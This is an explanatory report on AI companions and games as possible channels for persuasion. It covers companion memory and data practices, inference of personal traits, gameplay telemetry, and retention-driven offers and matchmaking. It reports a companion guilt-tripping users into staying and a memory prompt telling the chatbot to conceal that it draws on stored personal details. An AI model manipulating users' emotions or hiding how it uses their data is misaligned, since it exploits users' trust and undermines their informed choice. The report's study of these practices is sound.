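# Games and companion apps as routes for persuasive AI

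## What persuasive AI means for games and companion apps

An AI companion is a chatbot intended for a continuing, emotionally meaningful relationship with its user, rather than for tasks such as drafting emails. Some people talk to a companion every day, about things they tell few others. Video games hold people's attention for just as long, and some developers now let a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) write characters' dialogue while the game is running. Researchers and campaigners worry that a system that has detailed information about someone, and to which that person has grown attached, might be able to change how they vote, what they buy or whom they trust. This worry combines several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

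In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had people chat for fifteen minutes with a companion named Jessie and then send a message saying they were leaving. Some received the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers had modelled this line on replies from real companion apps, and it kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did.

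Twenty-six seconds would be only a small step toward using the same app to change votes or sell another company's mattress. The attempt to change votes could come from the app's owner, a paying client, an intruder, or conceivably the model itself, if training has left it with such a tendency. The subject also has to come up naturally, because a companion that interrupts a conversation about a bad day at work to praise a senator will seem odd. Knowing whether the user votes and what concerns them would help. The conversation then has to change the user's opinion, and the new opinion has to last as the user follows the news and talks with family. Because one vote rarely decides an election, this has to happen many thousands of times without users noticing and leaving.

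### Companions, assistants and game characters

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, writes that companions, unlike assistants, give empathetic rather than neutral answers, have no particular task to finish, and are designed to support a long-term bond. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. But companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out, so a companion is distinguished by its purpose and the settings that serve it.

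People don't always use a product as its maker intended, though. *Digital Companionship* (2025) places ChatGPT and the companion app Replika on a single spectrum, and reports that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, cites research in which people drifted into a relationship with an ordinary assistant while using it for work.

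A non-player character, or NPC, is any game character that software controls, such as a shopkeeper or an enemy soldier. Traditionally, a human writer composed every line. An AI character is an NPC whose speech a language model writes as the game runs, so it can answer whatever the player types or says. That makes it more attractive to anyone who wants to spread a message. A scripted shopkeeper can also voice a political opinion, but every player hears the same words and can't argue with it.

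The two kinds of product have also begun to resemble each other. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that game features such as levels were common. Linky gives users daily tasks and has a game centre with slot machines. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate.

### Persuasion and manipulation

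Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word in a similarly wide sense and treats manipulation as the harmful part of it. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. A manipulator avoids that examination, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, is a separate category. So is nudging, which rearranges the options, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level, although philosophers still argue over whether some nudges are manipulative.

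In fact they disagree about the whole concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; revised March 2026) reviews the candidate definitions and describes problems with the best known. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as well as is popularly believed, but a guilt trip would not, because its target is still reasoning. Another account, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, which fits misdirection well but nagging poorly. Jessie's plea, "Please don't leave", is a problem for both accounts. Nothing about it is hidden, and the user can think it over for as long as they like, but it exploits the good manners people bring to any goodbye. A usable definition therefore has to cover exploiting judgement as well as bypassing it: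 manipulation is influence that works by doing either, instead of by informing a person's judgement. Borderline cases will remain, and Bengio and colleagues call the distinction contentious in practice.

Definitions also differ on whether intent matters. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately subverting someone's reasoning. Rauh and colleagues use the term "dark pattern" for a design that steers users towards what serves the operator at the users' expense, whether or not the designer intended it. Leaving intent out seems more practical for AI, because a model may learn to guilt-trip users in training even though no engineer asked for it, and users are no better off for the lack of intent.

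Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm in itself, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide, and they measure its effects separately. Across experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's minds or behaviour. A transcript full of guilt trips is therefore good evidence of how an app treats people, but rather weak evidence of what it can get them to do.

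### Staying, spending and life outside the app

Operators track engagement, which is how long, how often and how intensely people use a product. The farewell experiment measured it in seconds, messages and words after the goodbye. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive of the companion platform Character.AI, has put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Many companion platforms earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues note that all of these bring in more when people stay longer.

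A persuader can try to keep the user in the app, which is called retention. It can also try to get the user to spend money there, for example on a subscription, a costume for the character or virtual gold. A third aim is to change the user's views or conduct outside the app, such as an opinion on immigration, a vote, a quarrel with a sister or the purchase of a mattress from another company. A sponsored recommendation belongs under this third aim, even though it involves spending, because it tries to influence what the user does outside the app.

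Most of the persuasion that researchers have documented in companion apps serves retention and spending. Rauh and colleagues found substantial dark patterns in all five of the apps they examined, and describe them as aimed at revenue and engagement. A company that can keep people talking against their will can't necessarily change how they vote. An operator finds out within seconds whether an appeal to stay has worked, and can try thousands of variants until one does. A sale gives an equally clear signal. But an operator with political aims can't see how users vote, and would have to rely on surveys, guesswork or whatever users mention. Political persuasion also asks more of people. Staying another half minute takes almost no effort, whereas a person may have a lot to lose by changing a settled opinion, and other people will be arguing the opposite.

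Three cases show how the definitions work.

Suppose someone playing a war game spends ten hours with a conscript, watches him die for a worthless hill, and comes away thinking worse of war. If the writers meant the game to have that effect, this is persuasion, and it concerns beliefs about the real world more than retention or spending. Whether it is also manipulation depends partly on whether the grief fits the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes inducing an emotion that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. Here the sadness is warranted, because wars do kill conscripts for worthless hills, and the player knew from the start that the story was fiction. A game that invented atrocities by a real, living people and let players take them for history would be manipulative, because the emotion would not fit the facts and players would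 not know the story was made up.

A countdown timer on a sale, such as "Forty per cent off, nine minutes left", has a different aim, which is to make the player spend. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models in conversation, has a category called false urgency, for time pressure that leaves the user no chance to reflect or cross-check. If the same discount returns with a new countdown the next morning, the deadline was a lie. If the offer does end, the timer is accurate, but the operator chose the deadline and may well have chosen it to keep players from stopping to think. In both cases, the timer doesn't change the player's views on anything beyond the shop.

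Honest advice from a companion can be hard to classify. Suppose a user asks whether to lend a cousin money, the companion sets out the considerations fairly, and the user decides against it. The companion has persuaded the user and affected what they do outside the app. By the definition above, this is not manipulation, since the user asked for reasons, got them and could weigh them. But suppose the user barely weighed them and went along because the companion had been kind for two years. People follow their friends' advice in the same way, often sensibly, but a friend has usually earned that trust partly by being right, while a companion may have earned it by being warm. The advice in this example did no harm. However, the same trust would make the user just as likely to follow bad advice, and whoever decides what the companion recommends could exploit that trust without lying.

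### How many people

De Freitas gives 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika, and more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, a companion system from China. These figures are uncertain. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, gives Character.AI 20 million monthly users, as does The Decoder. It is clearer that the market is growing. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, and Claypool reports 118 million downloads in 2024. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas cites, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily.

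Games are a far bigger market than companion apps. The research firm Newzoo expects 3.70 billion players in 2026, or 62% of everyone online, and revenue of $213.9 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Global players could reach 4 billion by 2029*. Companion apps were on course to earn a little over $120 million in 2025, less than a thousandth as much, according to an estimate Claypool cites. Newzoo also expects growth to depend increasingly on keeping existing players and earning more from them, which gives publishers a strong reason to get better at both. Newzoo's player count includes anyone who plays any game, mostly on a phone, so the number who ever talk to an AI character must be much smaller.

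Most people who look to AI for company use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so an account of persuasion that covered only companion apps would miss them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, a sample chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 4% who did so daily. Of that third, 68% used general-purpose systems and only 5% used an AI built for companionship. Far fewer people show signs of a strong bond. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 700 million weekly users they give, that is still about a million people, or some two-fifths of Replika's entire user base.

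### The argument in five premises

Put as strictly as possible, the case for worrying about games and companions as routes for persuasion runs like this:

1. The platform learns things about its users that help to influence them.
2. Users become attached to the characters they talk to.
3. Such knowledge, or such attachment, makes persuasion work better.
4. The platform gets occasions to persuade people on outside matters, meaning moments in ordinary use when a subject can come up without seeming out of place.
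5. Someone, or the model itself, uses those occasions on many people without effective resistance.

The argument requires either knowledge of the user or the user's attachment, not both. A strategy game might hold years of records on a player who feels nothing for its characters, while a companion might have a devoted user but a poor memory. Knowledge and attachment matter only if they make the AI more persuasive, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise. If that premise were false, a chatbot inside a game could still change minds, but no better than the same chatbot on a web page, and there would be little reason to single out games and companions.

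There would still be some reason for concern, because these apps have frequent chances to persuade their users. Bengio and colleagues doubt that cheap AI-written propaganda will have large effects, partly because getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. The maker of an app that someone opens every evening has already paid that cost. But users can close the app, or delete it if they find it creepy that their companion has suddenly started talking about tax policy. Journalists, rival sources of information, app stores or the law may also counter its influence. The last premise requires all of these checks to fail for a large number of people at once, which would be hard to achieve with a product that must also stay pleasant enough for people to keep using.

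## What people tell AI companions, and what is done with it

A companion app learns about its users mainly from what they tell it, starting before the first chat. According to Replika's *Privacy Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, new users give their birth date, pronouns and, if they wish, work status, and may answer questions about their goals, their relationships and what is on their mind. The company then stores the messages in both directions, any photos, videos and voice messages, a list of purchases, and a diary and set of memories. It also records which links and buttons people click and how they respond to its communications. From this data the company could work out, for example, that someone is loneliest on Sunday nights and whether a cheerful notification brings them back.

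Replika keeps text messages for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12, but it keeps memories and the diary for as long as the account exists. A memory can outlast the conversation it came from by years. Character.AI sets no fixed retention periods, according to an automated review of its July 2026 policy by the legal website Terms.Law (2026). Character.AI collects much the same data as Replika, plus data on how people interact with ads on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok.

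### How a remark becomes a memory

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It seems to remember because software saves information as text and gives it to the model again later. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot with this kind of memory for a trial at Google DeepMind and published its instructions in *Tailored to you*, so the steps are easy to follow.

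Say a user mentions that she dreads phoning her brother because they fell out over their mother's house. At the end of the day, a language model reads the transcript and writes down what it has learned about her. Its instructions are to include as much detail as possible, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue". So it should note the brother, the house and the dread, not just "family tension". After each later conversation, it merges the new details into the summary.

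Before the next chat, software adds the summary to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If she then asks for help planning the weekend, the model might use relevant details from the summary to suggest a short visit to her brother, somewhere other than the house. When a record grows too long to include in full, the software can search it and insert only the entries closest to what the user has just written.

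The model is also instructed not to reveal that it has the summary. For example, it should recommend the library as a good, quiet place to study without adding that it knows the user likes quiet places. This probably makes the conversation more natural, but it also makes it hard for users to tell which of their disclosures influenced a given reply.

ChatGPT can save notes during a conversation without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved notes from 80 users who had donated their histories, and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. The notes were mostly accurate, with 84% based directly on what the user had said. Character.AI gives users somewhat more control. According to Hwb, the Welsh government's education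 website, the characters remember recent chats, and users can choose facts for them to keep permanently.

Summaries can also distort what people said. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, compared ChatGPT conversations with the memories it made from them and found that passing symptoms tended to become lasting diagnoses. A week of bad sleep, for example, might be recorded as insomnia. In 2026 OpenAI announced "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into one continually updated memory. This gives such errors more chances to spread, but it also gives the system more chances to correct them.

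### Why people disclose so much

Zaman and Hoque studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information, a broad category that includes diet and exercise habits. A smaller share, 3.6%, posed a high privacy risk because it involved details such as a stigmatised condition or a precise location. The donors were ordinary ChatGPT users, many of them asking for help with something. Companions are designed to talk about the user's life, so they presumably collect more personal information.

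Some of the reasons are practical, since doctors in those four countries are often scarce or expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing. Zaman and Hoque also review research suggesting that a chatbot's polite, validating manner leads people to treat it as a confidant who won't judge them, and that most users wrongly assume that what they say stays inside one chat. Claypool quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who used the same idea to promote chatbots, saying that they "won't gossip about us behind our backs", so people can be honest with them. In a 2025 survey that Claypool cites, about a third of American teenagers had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

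Claypool argues that companies have a financial interest in getting people to share sensitive information and in keeping them online. Keeping people online also leads to more disclosure, since those who stay longer usually say more.

### What a model can infer

People also reveal things they never state. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a message that complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also recalls coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The paper shows how a reader could conclude from these details that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old, though the message states neither.

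Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the same 1,057 ChatGPT users. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of all donated messages. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student, and used the open model Llama 3.3 to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often the guesses are right with how many of the true cases they catch; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. For country and gender, it reached most of its full-history score with only the first 5% of a user's history.

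The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, so it misclassified half the women. It placed about half the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. But a persuader working on a large population can tolerate many mistakes, as advertisers do.

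The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. Searches were better than conversations for guessing religion and income, but worse for guessing age, education and how the person had voted, the last of which is the most useful to a political campaign.

Personality is harder to infer. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, compared models' estimates with people's measured traits and found only correlations below 0.26, so the estimates accounted for less than 7% of the differences between people. Other work has done better. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.37 for a system that analysed job interviews, and a project in which AI agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers with 85% accuracy. A companion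 app that someone talks to every evening for a year collects much more material than a two-hour interview.

If a user has said that she dreads phoning her brother, a persuader already knows where she is vulnerable and may not need a personality score. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time. The conversations were synthetic, however, and real people may be less forthcoming or less clear.

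### A five-day trial of personalisation

Information about a user might also help a chatbot by making the user feel close to it. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day. The second group's chatbot had the growing summary described above. The third group's chatbot had a profile drawn from a survey participants filled in beforehand, which covered income, personality, values and politics, among other things.

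Every day, participants picked one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, whichever chatbot they had. Average closeness was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Participants noticed the personalisation, rating those chatbots 0.8 to 0.9 points more personalised on a seven-point scale. They also found all three chatbots more competent and useful as the week went on.

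The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That seems likely, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The rise could partly come from answering the same questions five times, or from the topics, which ranged from the ingredients of a good relationship to planning a difficult conversation.

Memory may have led people to tell the chatbot more about themselves. A language model counted each participant's statements about their own feelings, opinions, experiences and circumstances. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and 0.25 with memory. The memory group didn't describe its conversations as more intimate, so people may have been disclosing more without realising it. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two groups' averages (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without personalisation) narrowly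 missed statistical significance.

After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people whose chatbot was not personalised. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.34 points for the chatbot with memory and 0.39 for the one with a survey profile. The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, only instructions to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference. After that, willingness rose faster in the survey group than in the group without personalisation.

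At the end, participants listed uses for a paperclip while an assistant suggested ten workable ideas and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible ideas. In an exploratory comparison, the memory group accepted more of the workable ideas, by about half an idea on average.

By then, people were more comfortable taking a personal problem to the chatbot than to a friend (by 0.62 points out of seven) or an expert such as a therapist (0.66). The gap for experts was smaller in the survey group, perhaps because a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine. In all groups, people became 0.74 points more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI.

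Over five days, people felt no closer to a chatbot that knew more about them, while ordinary repeated use seemed to increase both closeness and disclosure. Five days of assigned topics is short compared with years of voluntary use, and the chatbots were told to use only what people had stated and not to infer more.

### What companies do with the data

A company may do less with people's data than its privacy policy allows. Replika's policy allows less than some others. The company promises never to use conversations for marketing or advertising, but it sends Meta and Google information about sign-ups, purchases and the amounts paid in order to advertise Replika, subject to consent or an opt-out in many places. In much of the world it also sends a scrambled email address that they can match to their own accounts. Without seeing any conversations, Meta could therefore learn that someone pays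 for a companion.

Replika also passes conversation data to outside companies whose models help write the replies. It removes identifying details first, and its contracts forbid those companies from training on the data. Replika promises in its App Store listing that conversations are "not shared with any third parties", but its policy describes this sharing. Zaman and Garimella's results show that much can still be inferred from a conversation after explicit details are removed.

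Character.AI reserves broader rights. By Terms.Law's reading, it may use chats to train its models, draw inferences about users and tailor advertising. The privacy company DeleteMe notes that users in the European Economic Area and Britain can opt out of the training. CrushOn, a smaller companion service, lists chats as a source of health information and allows itself to use that information for advertising, according to an undated review by the Mozilla Foundation. None of this shows that either company has used what someone told a character to choose an ad.

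Both Replika and Character.AI ask users to leave sensitive information out of their chats. Replika's list includes health, political opinions and sex life, which users might want to discuss with a companion.

Facebook now uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise ads, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Its owner, Meta, offers companion characters on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI shows ads to ChatGPT users on its Free and Go plans, and its privacy policy lets it receive information from advertisers, including what users have bought from them. The Keyword, a trade publication, cites a report that OpenAI was aiming for about $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026. Anthropic promises to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads.

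The purchase data matter because a company can use them to learn whether an ad changed what someone did outside the app. A mattress seller can now report that the user bought a mattress, but no one can provide similar data on how the user voted.

Other uses are possible, but there is no evidence that they have happened. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, the privacy researcher Jennifer King imagines someone asking a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes. In her scenario, the system classifies the person as having a health problem, the person starts seeing ads for medication, and the information eventually reaches an insurer.

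Data can also leak. In September 2024, a breach of Muah.AI, a site for AI girlfriends, exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with users' prompts, many of them sexual. Anyone with such a file could blackmail the people in it, or pose as someone who understands them unusually well.

A company could try to change its users' views by changing the companion's instructions and letting the existing memory system fit the message to each person, without selling their chats or showing them an ad. Replika's policy rules out using data for a materially different purpose without further consent, which should cover this. But users would have trouble noticing if a company broke such a promise, because a companion already adapts what it tells them, often without revealing what information it is using.

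## What gameplay records reveal about players

Companion apps depend largely on what people choose to say, but games can collect information about players who say nothing, because the software has to register every move to respond to it. The automatic record of what a player does in a game, event by event, is called telemetry. Almost all modern games can send these records to remote servers, often dozens of signals a second, according to *Recommendations and best practices for data protection in video games* (2026), a guide from the Spanish (AEPD) and Belgian data protection authorities. Players often don't know how much the records contain.

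Most developers add an analytics company's code to their games to report events with names such as "level_start" or "shop_visit". In online games, the server can also keep a log, which often contains more because the server tracks all players at once. Developers can turn on more detailed logging for a chosen group, or test different financial settings on different players, without issuing a full update.

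### From a log to a prediction

Here is an invented log from one evening of an online archery game.

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 20:02:10 | session_start | one friend online |
| 20:03:05 | match_start | with friend |
| 20:11:40 | match_end | lost |
| 20:12:30 | match_start | with friend |
| 20:21:15 | match_end | lost |
| 20:22:05 | offer_shown | longbow, $4.99 |
| 20:22:31 | offer_closed | no purchase |
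| 20:23:10 | match_start | alone |
| 20:30:55 | match_end | lost |
| 20:31:10 | session_end | |

Software turns these rows into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour. In this example, the session lasted 29 minutes. The player lost three matches in a row, two of them played with a friend, and quit 15 seconds after the last one. She also looked at an offer for 26 seconds without buying.

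One evening's records reveal little about a player, since she may have stopped because dinner was ready. After a few months, they show whether she usually quits after three losses, whether she plays less when her friend is away, and what kinds of offers she accepts. A player model is a statistical model that uses features like these to predict a player's behaviour or traits. A company builds one by fitting it to data from past players whose later behaviour it already knows, such as whether they came back within a week. It can then apply the model to current players.

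Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, built a model of this kind at the games company Electronic Arts, using 36.9 million one-against-one matches by 1.68 million players. It predicted the chance that a player would go eight hours without another match. It used only the results, goal differences and timing of the player's last ten matches, the result of the upcoming match, and the number of matches played in the last eight hours, day, week and month. The predictions agreed well with what players did, particularly below 80%. Among players given a 30% chance of stopping, for example, about 30% stopped, although the model couldn't identify which ones would.

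A player's last three match results gave some indication of whether they would stop playing. In one Electronic Arts game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped for at least a week, compared with about 2.6% of those who had lost two and then won. The second figure was also lower than the 3.7% who stopped after three straight wins and the 4.9% who stopped after two wins and a loss.

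### What a player is worth to the company

Once a company can estimate who is about to leave, it can work out whether it is worth paying to keep them. An offer is worth making when the fall in the chance of leaving, multiplied by the player's expected future spending, exceeds the offer's cost. Suppose the archery player has a 0.40 chance of leaving and would spend another $12 if she stayed. A gift that costs the company $1 would cut her chance of leaving to 0.30:

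(0.40 − 0.30) × $12 − $1 = $0.20

The company gains 20 cents on average, so it sends the gift. It would lose 20 cents on a player who would spend only $8, but gain $11 on one who would spend $120, and could afford to make that player a far more generous offer. The gift may also cost the company less than its shop price, because a virtual longbow costs almost nothing to copy and the company mainly loses sales it would have made anyway.

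The formula doesn't account for the player's own interest. She may be glad of the gift and go on enjoying the game. But if she is a heavy spender who wants to quit because she needs the money for rent, the formula would make her especially attractive to win back, because her past spending and her chance of leaving are both high.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a gift lowers a player's chance of leaving. A model that predicts who will leave doesn't show who would stay because of a gift, since some players would stay anyway and others would leave even with one. The company can measure the effect by sending the gift to a random half of the players at risk and comparing them with the rest. Games suit such experiments because the offer, the purchase and the player's return all appear in the same log.

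### Guessing what a player is like

To influence a player outside the game, a persuader would need to know things like her income, temperament or politics, not just whether she will play tomorrow.

The AEPD guide lists dozens of traits that companies may infer from play, including risk aversion, tenacity, aggressiveness, impulsive spending and drug use. Privacy researchers had raised similar concerns earlier, for example in *Surveilling the gamers* (Kröger, Raschke and colleagues, 2023). But the guide's list gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence of regulators' concerns than of what a player model can do. A player who charges into every fight may be reckless by nature, or may have noticed that the game doesn't penalize dying.

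Spending is easier to predict than temperament in one respect, because the company can check its predictions against its receipts, but the reasons for the spending are harder to identify. *Deceptive Patterns in Immersive Environments* (Alabanza, Alabanza and David-John, 2026) cites research that associates frequent in-game purchases with problem gambling, and other work that links purchases more closely to social life, such as buying gifts or buying things when friends do. Forty purchases in a month could therefore come from someone with a gambling problem or from a generous player in a large guild. The order of events might help to tell them apart, since buying again seconds after each disappointing result looks different from buying what a friend bought yesterday. However, an association found across a group does not provide a reliable test for one person.

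The most detailed accuracy figures come from virtual reality, where the log includes players' movements. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice flying blocks in time to music. With the players' permission, the researchers downloaded up to 100 recordings of each person's head and hand movements from a public leaderboard, then used models to try to predict 50 survey answers from the movements alone. For each answer, they divided players into two groups, such as older and younger, and tested the models on equal numbers from each, so guessing would be right half the time.

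The models were right about height for 87% of players, age for 78%, marital status for 73% and income for 69%. The researchers suspect that some of these results are indirect. Older people are more likely to have married, for instance, so a model that can detect age from movement will often be right about marriage too. For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle of the range, which made the task easier than it would be with the general public.

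Predictions of the most sensitive traits were much weaker. Accuracy was 64% for substance use, 63% for sex and for mental disabilities, 62% for physical disabilities, and 58% for political orientation. With 50 traits tested, about two would reach the level of statistical significance found for political orientation by chance. Nair and colleagues warn that inferences about politics could expose players to targeted influence campaigns, but a campaign that relied on this model would send the wrong message to about two in five players. A larger sample or a newer model might improve accuracy.

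Few researchers have studied what movement reveals about people's intentions. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of headset movement data. Of the 62 that tried to extract private information, 49 tried to recognise individuals and only three tried to infer behaviour, intent or preference, a category that includes whether someone is about to buy something.

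### Recognising people by how they move

Movement is much better for identifying someone. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 55,541 Beat Saber players from the same leaderboard. They described each slice of a block with 232 numbers. Of these, 22 described the block and the cut. The rest summarised the position and rotation of the head and both hands, separately for the second before the slice and the second after, with figures such as the highest, lowest and average values.

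After training on about five minutes of play per person, the system identified the right player from the whole pool 94.33% of the time, using 100 seconds of new movement from a separate session. Accuracy was 73.20% with ten seconds of movement and 48% with two. Height and arm length helped considerably, and the researchers estimate that such measurements could distinguish as many as 4,000 people. To distinguish more people than that, the system had to rely on how they moved. Experienced players were the easiest to recognise. Accuracy was above 99.5% for those who had uploaded 100 or more recordings, probably because practice makes a person's swing more consistent.

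Everyone in this pool played the same game and had chosen to install leaderboard software for enthusiasts. Recognition becomes harder when the conditions change. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites one study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and another that reached 78.5% across five games. The size of the pool also matters. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that 50% accuracy is no better than guessing between two people, but thousands of times better than chance among 55,000.

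Recognising a player's swing is useful to a persuader mainly because it can connect records that the player meant to keep apart. Someone might use her real name in a fitness game and a false one in a virtual support group, with a different avatar in each. The company running a multiplayer game isn't the only one that could make the connection, because the server sends her movements to other players' machines, which need them to draw her avatar. Changing her username wouldn't prevent this, and most people can't easily change how they move.

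Virtual reality is still a small part of gaming, with nearly 10 million headsets sold in 2022 compared with the billions of people who play on phones, consoles and computers. The AEPD guide notes that the way someone handles a mouse or controller, or drives in a racing game, can also be used to track them. Matching nicknames is simpler and often works just as well, because many people use the same one everywhere.

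### Difficulty, offers and opponents

A game can act on these predictions without saying anything to the player. With adaptive difficulty, it becomes easier or harder depending on how the player is doing. If she has missed the same jump six times, the game may make the next ledge slightly wider. The AEPD guide describes tailoring rules and content to a player's skill and style as a common use of telemetry. Many players presumably benefit, since few people enjoy a game that is hopelessly hard or dull.

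The same measurements could help sell things. A game that detects when a level has become frustrating could widen a ledge, or leave it alone and offer the player better boots for $2. *Pay to Play* (2021), an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, describes a patent for a system that makes multiplayer matches difficult to encourage a purchase, then makes them easier once the player has bought and used the item.

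Personalised offers are a more established practice. According to the AEPD guide, companies in the industry build profiles to predict purchases, choose the timing and audience of advertising, and find "whales", the small number of players who spend unusually large amounts. The guide doesn't say which companies do this or how well it works. Alabanza and colleagues argue that headsets could take this profiling further by using eye and body movements to judge when someone is most likely to buy. They acknowledge that there are few examples of manipulative advertising in virtual reality so far, because relatively few people use it.

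Choosing a player's opponents is another way to influence her. Most competitive games try to match people of similar skill, on the theory that a fair match is the most enjoyable. Chen and colleagues instead proposed choosing the pairs that would keep the most people playing. Their system estimates each player's chance of leaving after a win, a loss or a draw, uses skill ratings to predict the result of every possible pairing, and selects the set of pairs with the lowest total chance of leaving.

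The paper's figures show how this could favour one player over another. Suppose a player who has just lost twice faces an opponent who has just won twice. If she wins, her chance of leaving is about 2.6% and his is about 4.9%, a total of 7.5%. If he wins, the chances are 5.1% and 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. The total is lower when she wins, so the system would match her with an opponent she is likely to beat. The opponent gets a worse match because he is less likely than she is to leave after losing.

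In simulations with pools of 200 to 500 players, the system kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. With 100 players, it kept slightly fewer. The researchers calculate that the advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, assuming the same gain every round. The test was also circular. The simulated players left according to the same model that the system used to choose their opponents, so the test didn't show how the system would perform if the model were wrong. Real players might also notice the pattern and resent it.

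A later study reached a similar conclusion with data from the chess site Lichess. Its model accounts for how players react to recent wins and losses, and plans several matches ahead. Across 5.4 million matches, the study estimated that this approach would increase engagement by 4% to 6% over ordinary skill matching, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). This estimate also comes from a model, not from an experiment that changed players' opponents. Still, an increase of a few per cent is plausible and would be worth a lot of money to a game with millions of players.

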